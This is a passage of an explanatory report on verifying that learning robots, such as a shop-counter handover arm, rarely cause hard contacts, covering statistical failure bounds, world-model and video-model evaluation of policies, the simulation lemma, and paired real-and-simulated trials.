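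The operating distribution is often unknown, and any error in f carries over to the weights. O'Kelly and colleagues could learn theirs from traffic recordings. Capito and colleagues found no testing standard that specifies how often a legged robot should expect a push of a given strength, so they assumed a bell curve. If handover testers saw 30 wet mugs in 3,000 filmed handovers at a shop counter, the observed share would be 1% but its upper bound would be about 1.4%, and the bound on hard contacts would rise by at least the same factor. The method is still worthwhile, because filming handovers between people costs far less than running robot trials. The assumptions behind any such guarantee include a suitable operating distribution and a test set-up that reflects the real system well enough, according to DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a plain-language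 account of the work by Dietrich and colleagues.

Testing the most dangerous conditions can also hurt more volunteers. A robot that exactly meets the safety target, and whose hard contacts all happen with wet mugs, would strike a volunteer an average of 0.03 times in 300 ordinary trials and three times in 300 wet-mug trials. The better the testers are at targeting, the more often someone gets hurt, and an ethics board is unlikely to approve the trials if the injuries could be severe. Testers can avoid this by using a padded dummy hand with a force sensor. But a dummy doesn't pull on the mug, let go too soon or jerk away, so they would have to show that the robot's hard contacts don't depend on how the person reacts.

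## If a robot learns from little data, can it also be verified with little data?

Some robots now learn a task from about an hour of real practice, with the help of a world model. Even if an hour is enough to learn handovers, a few hours may not be enough to verify them, because a robot learns mostly from ordinary episodes, while verification depends on events that almost no episode contains.

### How a world model saves real practice

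A training episode is one run of the robot while it is still learning its policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error, guided by a reward score. Each real episode shows only the consequences of the actions the robot took, so learning this way usually takes many episodes.

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, showed on four physical robots how a world model reduces that number. Their program stores the robot's sensor readings, actions and rewards. One network compresses each reading into a short code, a second learns to predict the next code from the current code and action, and a third predicts the reward. The program then starts from a stored situation and predicts 16 steps ahead, with the policy choosing the actions. It runs thousands of these imagined episodes in parallel. The policy trains on them while the robot keeps moving and collecting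 data, which the program uses to correct the model.

Starting with untrained networks and no simulator, a four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in one hour. Two robot arms took 8 and 10 hours to learn to move objects between bins at close to human speed. In one hour, SAC, a standard method without a world model, taught the four-legged robot to roll over but not to stand or walk.

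Newer systems learn harder tasks. In *WorldSample*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an arm on five tasks, including insertion and assembly. They slightly varied the actions from each real episode and used a world model to predict what the cameras would have shown. The arm averaged 82% success after 64 minutes of training per task, compared with 56% after 83 minutes for the same set-up without a world model. Success on assembly was only 42% after two hours. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes several systems that outperformed their human demonstrators on a single task after hours of real practice.

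Robots can also learn quickly without a world model. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) cites work by Smith and colleagues, whose four-legged robot learned to walk forward in 20 minutes this way. Wu and colleagues' wheeled robot learned to drive to a target in two hours with a world model, and a method without one did about as well. A world model may save more real data when the robot has several tasks to learn. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) reports that a planner can reuse one learned model of a soft robot for new tasks without more real data.

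These times count only practice on the robot. Wu and colleagues' robots learned from scratch, but Xue and colleagues started with 20 human demonstrations and a model pretrained on video, so their 64 minutes don't include much of the data behind the result. Hou and colleagues name large-scale video generation as one of two developments behind the current interest in world models, because it teaches a model general patterns of motion.

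The pretrained model still needed the robot's own data. Xue and colleagues found that it predicted their robot's camera images poorly, and that demonstrations helped only a little. Adding practice episodes improved image accuracy by 19.4 decibels over demonstrations alone, reducing squared pixel error by a factor of roughly 87. They suggest that practice helps because it includes failures and recoveries. Pretraining may improve predictions, but videos recorded elsewhere do not count as trials of the handover policy.

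### Why rare events don't get cheaper

Almost every training episode helps the robot improve its average performance. If the gripper closes two centimetres too far to the left, the camera records the error and the next update can reduce it. But an event of probability r occurs only about once in 1/r episodes. Suppose a customer's sleeve catches on the gripper in 1 handover in 10,000, and the arm pulls the customer's hand hard against the counter as it withdraws. The chance that 500 training episodes contain no caught sleeve is 0.9999^500, or about 95%.

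| Number of episodes | Chance that none contains a 1-in-10,000 event | Upper bound after as many clean trials of a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 95.1% | 0.60% |
| 5,000 | 60.7% | 0.06% |
| 29,956 | 5.0% | 0.01% |

The last row gives the number of clean trials needed to verify the handover target, which is also the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of recording at least one caught sleeve, because both come from the same formula. A learner that needs only 500 episodes is therefore more likely to have missed the event than one that needs 5,000. At 20 handovers an hour, a robot that learns in 64 minutes makes about 21 handovers, and the chance that none of them includes a caught sleeve is 99.8%.

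The training data may still contain many hard contacts, because a half-trained policy controls the robot poorly. A world model can learn what a collision looks like from these contacts. But most come from mistakes that the finished policy no longer makes, so they reveal little about its remaining failures.

Even gains in average performance can shrink when starting conditions vary. *WoVR+* (2026) trained a world model on 500 rollouts, or runs of a policy, and used it to generate extra training data. Success rose from 71% to 91% when the starting arrangements were fixed, but only from 72.66% to 76.56% when they varied. The last two figures match 93 and 98 successes in 128 runs, a difference that chance could easily produce.

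Faster learning barely changes the total time needed to train and verify a robot, since the 29,956 trials take 104 days whether it learned in one hour or ten. Faster learning helps more if training and testing share 300 real runs. Training with 50 runs instead of 200 leaves 250 for testing instead of 100. If the robot never fails in those tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.2% instead of about 3%.

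### How accurate would the world model have to be?

If testers count failures inside a world model, Kearns and Singh's 2002 simulation lemma limits how far that count can be from the truth. The limit depends on the model's one-step error, ε, measured in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probability the model gives to any set of next states and the true probability. If ε is 1%, the model's predicted distribution of next states overlaps the true distribution by at least 99% at each step.

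Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how this overlap shrinks. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of it, so after H steps at least (1 − ε)^H remains. The predicted and true failure probabilities can differ only in the part that no longer overlaps, so

|p_model − p_real| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

If a handover takes ten seconds and the policy chooses 20 actions a second, H is 200. For the possible error in the failure probability to stay below 1 in 10,000, ε must be below 1 in 2 million.

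Lobel and Parr's bound is much tighter than Hε when the model is poor. With an ε of 1%, Hε is 2, which is impossible for a difference between probabilities, while their bound is 87%. With an ε of 5 in 10 million, the two bounds are practically the same. Lobel and Parr also use a pair of two-state worlds to prove that their bound is the best possible without further assumptions. For handovers, the equivalent pair is a model in which the arm never strikes anyone and a real arm that strikes with probability ε at every step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how engineers train the model rather than from tighter analysis.

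Engineers who use a world model for training can partly avoid this accumulation of errors. Wu and colleagues' imagined episodes last 16 steps, and a separate network estimates the reward from later steps. *AcceRL* (2026) also starts many imagined episodes from each real one, and keeps them short because errors compound. But testers who want the failure probability of a whole handover have to predict all 200 steps.

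Checking that ε is small enough would take about as many real trials as testing the robot itself. Even if testers could tell from a single observation whether a prediction was wrong, they would need about 6 million correct predictions in a row to rule out an error rate of 5 in 10 million. At 200 predictions per handover, that is about 30,000 real handovers, and probably more, because predictions within a handover are not independent.

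For most models, however, the bound is pessimistic. It assumes that the model is wrong at every step and that every error affects safety. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula that counts errors only in situations the policy reaches, and only as much as they change the predicted outcome. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. A model that always gets the reflection on a mug wrong could have a total variation error of 1 and still predict every hard contact correctly. If errors matter only during the half-second when the person takes the object, 10 of the 200 steps count, and ε can be 20 times larger. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the situations the policy visits instead of the largest error anywhere.

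A model can have a small average error and still miss a rare failure such as the caught sleeve. Suppose the model is perfect except that it omits this event, which happens once in 10,000 handovers and always causes a hard contact. At 200 steps per handover, the model makes one serious error in 2 million steps, so its average one-step error is 5 in 10 million. It still underestimates the failure probability by the event's full probability, 1 in 10,000.

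### Models that pass the check and leave out a rule

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies omissions like this in board and card games. The paper and its sequel are single-author preprints on toy systems, so they show how the problem arises but not how often it affects robots. In both, a language model writes a world model as a program, and a planner uses the program to choose actions. The program passes if it reproduces every transition in a sample of random runs.

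In one game, Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of the skilled ones. A program without the rule could pass the check with 100% accuracy, and it was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner visited. Yet over 4,800 games, a planner using the incomplete rules won 40.4% of the time, compared with 49.5% for one using the full rules. Aguilar Martín calculates the expected harm by multiplying the harm from playing without the rule by (1 − r)^N, the chance that N random games all miss it. The same formula, (1 − r)^N, gave 95% for the 500 training episodes.

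Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, moved on to a physics simulation in which a cart could collect a small reward on its left or try for a larger one behind a wall on its right. With the wall at its farthest position, only 0.24% of random runs touched it, so a check of 300 runs would miss it 49% of the time. A program that omitted the wall predicted that the cart would coast through to the larger reward. The planner therefore drove the cart into the wall, where it got stuck in every episode.

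Having the rare event in the data helped only in simple cases. When the sample included contacts with the cart's wall or a similar stop on a pendulum, the GPT-5.x language models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle was a region in a plane, they did not recover the rule in any of 156 attempts. These results are for language models writing programs, and a neural network trained on video might do better or worse.

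These planners turned a rare omission into a common failure because the missing rule made a bad plan look good. A handover policy trained in a world model could do the same. If the model's training data doesn't show customers pulling back from a fast approach, the policy may learn to approach fast. But these failures would be common in use, so a few real trials of the finished policy would probably reveal them. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, replacing one of 2,000 random games with one played by a trusted planner was enough to expose the error. The policy gains nothing from catching a sleeve, so that failure stays rare in use, and 300 real trials will probably miss it too.

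### Can a model predict what it has never seen?

A model might still predict an event missing from its training data. Aguilar Martín points out that no learner can recover an omitted rule from the sample alone, but that prior knowledge or a written specification can supply it.

Physics is one source of such knowledge. A model built on equations of motion can predict how fast a particular mug will fall without data from dropping it. *Data-Driven Physics Embedded Dynamics with Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupeds* (2026) builds physical structure into a four-legged robot's learned dynamics and tests the controller on hardware. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) cites a paper on using a partly structured model to learn to walk from three minutes of real-world data. Physics describes the arm and the mug better than the customer, whose reactions don't follow from equations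 of motion.

Rare events can also be combinations of more common ones. Suppose a hard contact happens when a customer reaches early while the arm is carrying something heavy. If early reaches and heavy loads each occur in 1 handover in 100, independently of each other, they occur together in 1 in 10,000. The 500 training episodes would probably include about five early reaches and five heavy loads, but no handover with both. A model that has learned how early reaches and heavy loads each affect the movement might predict what happens when they occur together.

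Some evidence suggests that contact data can be extended in this way. *WorldContact* (2026) used a world model to expand 25 simulated bag-lifting sequences to 150. A policy trained on the larger set lifted a real bag in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 13 of 20 for a policy trained on the original 25. The larger set probably improved average success, but 19 successes in 20 trials are still compatible with a failure rate of about 22%.

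In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example of the opposite outcome. They trained a world model on images of a simple car that had to avoid two danger zones, but the training data never showed the car entering one of them. When they used the model to predict a drive into that zone, the car jumped to a safe position in the predicted images. A tester counting failures inside this model would have recorded a safe run.

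Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the same next state and treat strong disagreement between them as a danger to avoid. They set the disagreement threshold using held-out examples of familiar situations. This limits how often the system mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one, which can happen when the networks agree on the same wrong prediction. Prior knowledge can also mislead. Five of the programs in Aguilar Martín's second paper contained an obstacle that the language model had made up and that the sample could not rule out.

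Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* that realistic video is not enough evidence that a model's predictions are correct. A better test would be to remove one kind of event from the training data, record what the model predicts for it, and then stage the event on the real robot. If the model predicted the outcome correctly for all 30 kinds of event tested this way, the testers could conclude with 95% confidence that it gets at most 9.5% of such kinds wrong.

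That conclusion applies to events nobody has thought of only if they resemble the hidden ones. This resemblance is hard to defend, since engineers have to think of an event before they can hide it. The test also doesn't measure how often events happen. A model that correctly predicts what follows a caught sleeve may not predict how often sleeves catch, so the testers would have to get that number elsewhere, for instance from filmed handovers.

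### Can training episodes count as trials?

Training episodes cannot replace test trials, because trials require a fixed policy and training keeps changing it. Wu and colleagues' program, for example, updates the policy while the robot is moving. Even if the last 300 training episodes contained no hard contact, they would not count as 300 clean trials of the final policy, which has not yet made a handover.

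The episodes do support a weaker claim, because each one tests the version of the policy that ran it. If the testers chose the 300 episodes in advance and drew the situations from the operating distribution, they could bet against each version in turn, as in an anytime-valid test. If there were no failures, they could conclude that the average failure probability of those versions is at most 0.99%. Applying this figure to the final policy would require assuming that it is no more dangerous than the average version. That may well be true if the policy improves steadily, but a higher task success rate doesn't prove it.

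Xue and colleagues also let people correct the robot during practice, and an episode with a correction can't be counted as a trial of the robot acting on its own.

Data about the world are easier to reuse than data about a policy, because a mug falls the same way whichever policy drops it. But the data must still cover what the new policy does. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma with two sources of error: the model's error on the kind of data it learned from, and the difference between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the data. This difference grows as training moves the policy away from its earlier versions.

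Zhu and colleagues show that one audit of the world can support claims about any number of later policies, including policies that engineers choose after seeing the results. The audit has to sample every action in every situation, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy required. For an accuracy of 5 in 10 million, their formula gives more than ten trillion samples of each action in each situation, even in a world with only two situations. The audit may be practical for choosing between policies that differ a lot, but not for bounding rare harm.

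Testers should check a world model on episodes that were not used to train it, because a model can reproduce its training episodes without predicting new ones correctly. Fresh episodes also give testers another chance to see a rare event, but that chance is small. An event that occurs in 1 in 10,000 episodes has a 92% chance of not appearing in any of 500 training episodes and 300 fresh ones.

If a robot keeps learning after it enters service, its earlier trials go out of date. Wu and colleagues trained one of their robot arms after sunset. Its performance collapsed at sunrise, when strong light fell across the scene, but recovered after about five hours of further learning. An operator would welcome that recovery but would then be running an untested policy.

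## How well do world models predict a robot's failures?

An operator whose robot keeps learning could test each new version in a world model before using it around customers. The test would take computing time instead of robot time, and nobody could get hurt. But it would support a safety claim only if the model predicted failures where the real robot fails. Several groups have checked this by running the same policies in a world model and in a reference setting, either a real robot or a physics simulator. Their results seem at first to contradict each other.

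### Running a policy inside a video model

To test a policy inside a video model, testers start with one image of the scene and an instruction. The policy outputs its next movements, and the video model generates the frames that the cameras would record during those movements. The policy then chooses its next movements from the generated frames, and this repeats until the episode ends. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the policy reacts to what the model generates. An early mistake in the video can therefore change everything the policy does afterwards. A person or a vision-language model then watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

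In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) describe a test of this kind at Google DeepMind. They started with Veo 2, which generates video from text, and trained it further on robot recordings until it could continue a scene from one image and a list of robot poses. Their robot has two arms and four cameras. The model generates all four views together, so an object hidden from one camera may still appear in another view.

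To judge such a model, researchers compare its predicted success rates with the real ones for several policies, usually with two measures. Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, shows how closely the predicted and real rates follow a straight line. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) shows how badly the model misorders the policies:

MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ,

where n is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the model puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes its worst misordering, measured by the real gap between the two policies. If two policies succeed 50% and 60% of the time and the model swaps them, the MMRV is 0.10.

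Correlation and MMRV can both be perfect even when the predicted success rates are far off. Suppose four policies succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and the model predicts 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, although every prediction is half the true rate.

### Evidence that world models can rank policies

Choromanski and colleagues compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typos or were in another language. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people scored the videos. The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

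The researchers also tested conditions that the policies had not met in training. An image-editing program added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. A second version of Veo filled in the other three camera views, and the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects to check the predictions. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar objects most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, though the correlation is only a rough estimate because it covers so few kinds of change. The model also compared five policies well when the background changed or a toy appeared. All five did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made them hard to tell apart. Including these checks, the study used more than 1,600 real trials.

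Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the highest agreement, in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. They took six robot policies from a public ranking, each with 90 matched real sessions, and asked GPT-5 to judge the generated videos. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.41 percentage points on average. The MMRV was 0.002, which came from a single predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success in 90.

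With only six policies, the usual 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.84 to nearly 1. The test was also easier than a closed-loop test, because the world model received the movements that each policy had made on the real robot, so the policy never had to react to a generated frame. Those movements may even have revealed the outcome, since a robot that misses a cup will often reach for it again. An operator would not have these recordings for a policy that hasn't yet run on the real robot.

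Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) do test world models in closed loop in *GigaWorld-1*. Their benchmark contains 2,989 paired trajectories from eight tasks. About half come from people steering the robot, and the rest from policies that sometimes failed. The researchers also collected 324,000 short video segments from entries to a public competition, which make up roughly 11,000 to 16,000 full episodes of 20 to 30 segments each. Three people scored each episode from 0 to 3, giving a 2 or 3 only if the video predicted the correct outcome. Ma and colleagues found that the best evaluators were the models that kept following the robot's actions over a long episode, which weren't always the ones with the most realistic pictures.

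Their scale measures task success better than it measures contact, because a video with the right outcome but unrealistic collisions can still score 2 out of 3. This makes it less suitable for the handover robot, where the collision is the outcome that matters.

WorldGym, an earlier system by Quevedo and colleagues, also runs policies inside a video model. Choromanski and colleagues say it tests policies on tasks like those in the training data, while their own system also tests them in edited scenes, including dangerous ones.

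### Searching for hazards in edited scenes

Testers can use a video model to simulate situations that would be too dangerous to stage with a real robot. Choromanski and colleagues generated tabletop scenes with matching instructions and used a language model to filter them. They kept a scene only if it contained a hazard, if judging the danger required both the picture and the instruction, and if something was ambiguous, such as which bottle to pick up. They avoided instructions that are dangerous from the wording alone, because a separate filter can reject those without running the robot.

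In one generated video, a person's hand was near a red block. The instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the policy moved the gripper towards the block and touched the hand. In another, the policy closed a laptop while scissors were still inside. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved as predicted.

This is good evidence that the method can discover failures, including one close to the handover problem. But Choromanski and colleagues don't report how often the real robot does something dangerous in a scene where the model's video looked safe. To estimate that rate, they would have had to run the real robot in such scenes. The two confirmed examples also don't establish how often a predicted hazard is real. Even if the researchers had picked both at random, the result would be consistent with up to 78% of predicted hazards being false.

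A video also doesn't measure force. A gripper touching a hand at 100 newtons can look the same as one touching it at 150, though only the second exceeds the handover robot's limit of 140. Choromanski and colleagues say their model still has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects. In one of their videos, a new object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Their episodes are also slightly shorter than a ten-second handover.

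### Evidence that world models miss failures

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how and how often policies fail inside world models. Their main comparison used RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots, as the reference. They ran five policies on 20 tasks in the simulator, 50 times each, and repeated the runs in seven world models. They also ran the simulator a second time to see how much results vary by chance.

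Even for plain success rates, the agreement was much weaker than in the Veo study. For the best model, DW05, the correlation across the five policies within each task averaged 0.597. The other six models ranged from −0.307 to 0.260. Repeated simulator runs reached 0.942, so chance variation explains little of the models' weak agreement.

The world models were worse at predicting the stage at which a policy would fail. Zhang and colleagues divided each task into stages, such as grasping, moving and placing, and labelled the stage of each failure. They checked whether policies that often failed at a given stage in the simulator also did so in the world model. The correlations ranged from −0.123 to 0.095, compared with 0.903 for the repeated simulator runs. In a task that required the robot to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed in the simulator while grasping the small block in 66% of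 runs and while placing it in 16%. In a world model called DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%, which would have led an engineer to work on placing rather than grasping.

The third test is the most relevant to rare harm. Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy much less reliable, such as moving an object a few centimetres or turning it. They chose 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose simulated success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. The seven world models understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

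Choosing pairs with large differences partly explains the 95.2%. When the true drop is 100 points, any error must understate it. This doesn't explain the models' poor results on the simpler task of identifying which condition was worse. The best model for each kind of change was correct 68.5% of the time for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. Repeated simulator runs agreed at least 95% of the time.

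For handovers, a model with this weakness could miss a danger that arises only in a narrow range of conditions, such as a grip that becomes unsafe when the customer's hand is slightly too close. It would also work poorly for importance sampling, because testers would use it to choose which dangerous conditions to sample.

### Successes predicted for actions that fail

Another way to test a world model is to keep the starting scene the same and change only the robot's actions. The benchmark MiraBench (Yang et al., 2026) tests whether models follow the given actions, respect physics and avoid predicting success too readily. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) reports that MiraBench revealed a bias towards predicting success. It uses MiraBench's ways of spoiling an action to find out how deep this bias goes and whether more training can remove it.

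They took recorded runs in which a simulated robot succeeded and altered the movements from a chosen moment on, for example by making the gripper close too loosely or let go too early. They then ran each altered version to see whether it failed. This produced 484 verified failures for the main test, along with 1,196 altered runs that still succeeded.

Xu and colleagues tested Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a value for how well the task will go. Its average value was 0.601 for the failures and 0.603 for their successful counterparts, so changing a good action into a bad one made almost no difference to the value. After further training on the official data, the model still gave 80% of the failures a value above 0.5, the threshold for a predicted success. The 80% is based on these values, not on people's judgments of the videos. A randomly chosen success had a higher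 value than a randomly chosen failure 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues repaired the model with a method they call CureWM, training it further on 242 failures and 580 successes made by altering other recorded runs. The share of failures scored as successes fell to 30% in the main repaired model and ranged from 30% to 43% across four separately trained versions. The chance of scoring a random success above a random failure rose to 74.3%. But the main model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful runs, up from 31%.

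The improvement depended on how the action had gone wrong. For a grip that was too loose, the chance of ranking a success above a failure rose from 45% to 86%. When the altered movements made the arm oscillate during contact, that chance stayed at about 51%. For a tilted wrist, the ranking improved, but false alarms almost doubled, from 35% to 68%. Leaving one type of failure out of the training data gave mixed results. With wrist tilt left out, the model did worse on one of two groups of tilt failures. A repaired model may therefore still miss types of failure that were not in its training data.

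The method does have an advantage for rare failures, because engineers can make the failures themselves. When Xu and colleagues ran a policy normally for 8,000 simulated episodes, they collected 238 failures, most of them on two of the ten tasks. A handover robot at the target rate would average less than one hard contact in 8,000 handovers. The model also separated success from failure better after training on deliberately made failures. With 140 of them, the gap between its average values for success and failure was 0.124, compared with 0.014 after training on 140 failures from normal runs. Engineers could make handover failures in a similar way, using recorded movements and a padded dummy hand.

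Xu and colleagues also repaired a video model for a physical arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. They counted a prediction as a success if its final image was closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. By this measure, a model trained further only on successful runs predicted success for 27 of 30 failures, and the repaired model did so for 10 of 30. Three people outside the project also judged generated videos of 15 of the failures. By majority vote, they saw a success in eight videos from the model before repair and in none from the repaired model. These judgments support the improvement, although the sample is small. Repairing the model with cup data didn't help when the arm had to pick up a cube.

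Tu and colleagues found a similar weakness in other video models. They tested seven models, including their own, on 100 successful and 100 failed runs, and used a program to infer the robot's movements from each generated video. The movements inferred from the videos by OSCAR's world model were about 60% further from the true ones in failed runs than in successful ones, compared with about 2% for their own model. They trained it on corrupted actions without any video of the resulting failures, rewarding it for following the actions and for keeping the physics plausible.

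### How a model can rank policies well and still miss failures

The favourable and unfavourable results come from different models and tests, but a single model could produce both. To rank policies with very different success rates, a model only has to predict their common failures roughly. Many of these failures are easy to see. In the Veo study, the best policy often failed with unfamiliar objects because it reached for a familiar one instead, such as a banana when told to move a pink brush. A model can predict that mistake without modelling contact forces.

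Rare harm hardly affects either measure. A hard contact in 1 of 10,000 handovers changes a success rate by 0.01 percentage points, and the average error of Tu and colleagues' model was 241 times as large. Suppose one policy makes hard contact once in 10,000 handovers, another does so once in 1,000, and a model wrongly ranks the second as safer. The MMRV, if calculated from the rates of clean handovers, would be 0.0009, less than half of the 0.002 that Tu and colleagues report as a near-perfect result. The trials used to check the models would also reveal little, since even 1,600 of them have only about a 15% chance of containing a 1-in-10,000 event.

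A model can underestimate success on average and still predict success for actions that fail, so the Veo model's low predicted success rates are not in themselves a safety margin. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of trials, and a model predicts success in 60% of them at random, whatever the robot does. The model underestimates the policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, yet it predicts success for 60% of the failures.

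In Xu and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-10, a set of longer simulated tasks, the model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successful runs. It gave nearly everything a low value and couldn't tell good actions from bad ones. They therefore recommend reporting false alarms and how well a model separates successes from failures, alongside the share of failures missed.

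Telling actions apart is also harder than ranking policies. Tu and colleagues adapted their world model to 90 simulated tasks and used it to predict the results of four possible movements at each decision. A second model scored the predictions, and the robot made the movement with the best score. Its success rate rose only from 27.8% to 30.0%. The gain could also be small because all four movements were poor or because the second model scored them badly. Still, a high correlation across policies doesn't guarantee that a world model can identify the one dangerous movement.

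As with human scorers, false alarms would far outnumber real hard contacts. Suppose the main repaired model's error rates on the 484 failures and 1,196 successes also applied to hard contacts. In 10,000 simulated handovers by a robot that exactly met the target of one hard contact, the model would then raise about 3,800 false alarms and have a 30% chance of missing the one real hard contact. To correct the count, testers would need real trials to measure how often the model errs in each direction.

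### Can testers notice when the model is wrong?

A world model would be much safer to use if its bad predictions could be detected in advance. Seo and colleagues' filter tries to detect them by measuring how much the predictions of several networks disagree. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this on a simulated car that learned to drive on an ordinary surface and then met a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the same ordinary motion, so their predictions were wrong but still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle.

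Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. After each step, their program compares the state that the world model predicted with the state it infers from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to estimate how far off the next prediction might be, and evaluates safety at the worst state within that distance. When the car entered the slippery patch, the errors grew and the program steered it away in time.

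The method is designed to protect a robot while it is working. It needs a real camera image after every prediction, so it can't flag a mistake in a trial run entirely inside the model. Handover testers could still compare predictions with camera images during their 300 real trials. If the predictions drift whenever a customer wears gloves, for example, the testers would know not to rely on simulated handovers with gloves.

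A good average result in this check wouldn't be enough. Cao and Bansal prove that, with high probability, the prediction error exceeds the allowed distance in at most a chosen share of time steps, plus a small margin that shrinks as the run gets longer. At a share of 5%, the guarantee permits at least 10 bad predictions in a 200-step handover, enough to cover the entire half-second in which the person takes the object.

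## Can simulated trials replace real ones in a failure bound?

A simulator that is often wrong can still reduce the number of real trials needed to estimate an average, such as a success rate, if testers measure its errors and correct for them. They do this by running pairs of trials, one real and one simulated, from matching conditions. The same statistics apply to world models and hand-built physics simulators. For a bound on rare harm, the correction does not reduce the number of real trials needed unless testers can also show that the simulator predicts a known share of the real failures.

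### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Prediction-powered inference combines a few real measurements with many cheap predictions. For example, people can classify a few hundred galaxies by eye while a vision model classifies the rest. In robot testing, the simulator makes the predictions. Let yᵢ be the outcome of a real trial, zᵢ the outcome of the simulated trial paired with it, and z′ⱼ the outcome of an extra simulated trial with no real partner. With n pairs and N extra simulated trials, the estimate of the real average is

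(1/N) · Σ z′ⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − zᵢ).

Suppose a robot completes 80% of its handovers in reality but only 60% in the simulator. The first term is about 0.60. In the paired trials, the real robot succeeds about 20 percentage points more often than the simulated one, so the second term is about 0.20 and the sum is about 0.80. The simulator's average error enters the two terms with opposite signs and cancels, so the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this for any predictor. The proof requires that the predictor was not trained on the real trials used for the correction, and that every situation in the formula comes from the operating distribution.

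A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise instead. The variance of the estimate is

Var(z)/N + Var(y − z)/n.

The testers can shrink the first term as far as they like by running more simulations, but only more real trials can shrink the second. Simulation therefore helps only if the differences y − z vary less than the real outcomes y. A simulator that scores every trial exactly 0.2 too low is as good as a perfect one, because the difference never varies. If a simulator's errors are unpredictable, the differences can vary more than the real outcomes, and the testers would do better to use the real trials alone.

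### What paired trials saved on a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues apply this formula in a method called SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to make a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They then recreated the arm, cameras and table in a physics simulator. They tested two policies. The first had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose policy that they had trained further on seven objects. They scored each run from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (completed task).

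To make the pairs agree, the researchers used the same random seed for the real and simulated runs, and averaged 20 simulated runs from positions within a two-centimetre square around the real position. They repeatedly drew 60 pairs at random from their collection and computed intervals at an error level of 10%.

| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
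|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, each of the 60 real scores is an average over five physical runs, so the researchers needed 300 runs even with the simulator. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulation would have helped little, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from the differences between real and simulated scores.

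The last row is the most relevant to a handover robot because it covers a policy that nearly always succeeds. The researchers left out the hardest starting position, which raised the average score to 0.98 and removed the saving. With so few failures, the real scores hardly varied, so the simulator had little variation to predict but still made errors. As a result, the differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores.

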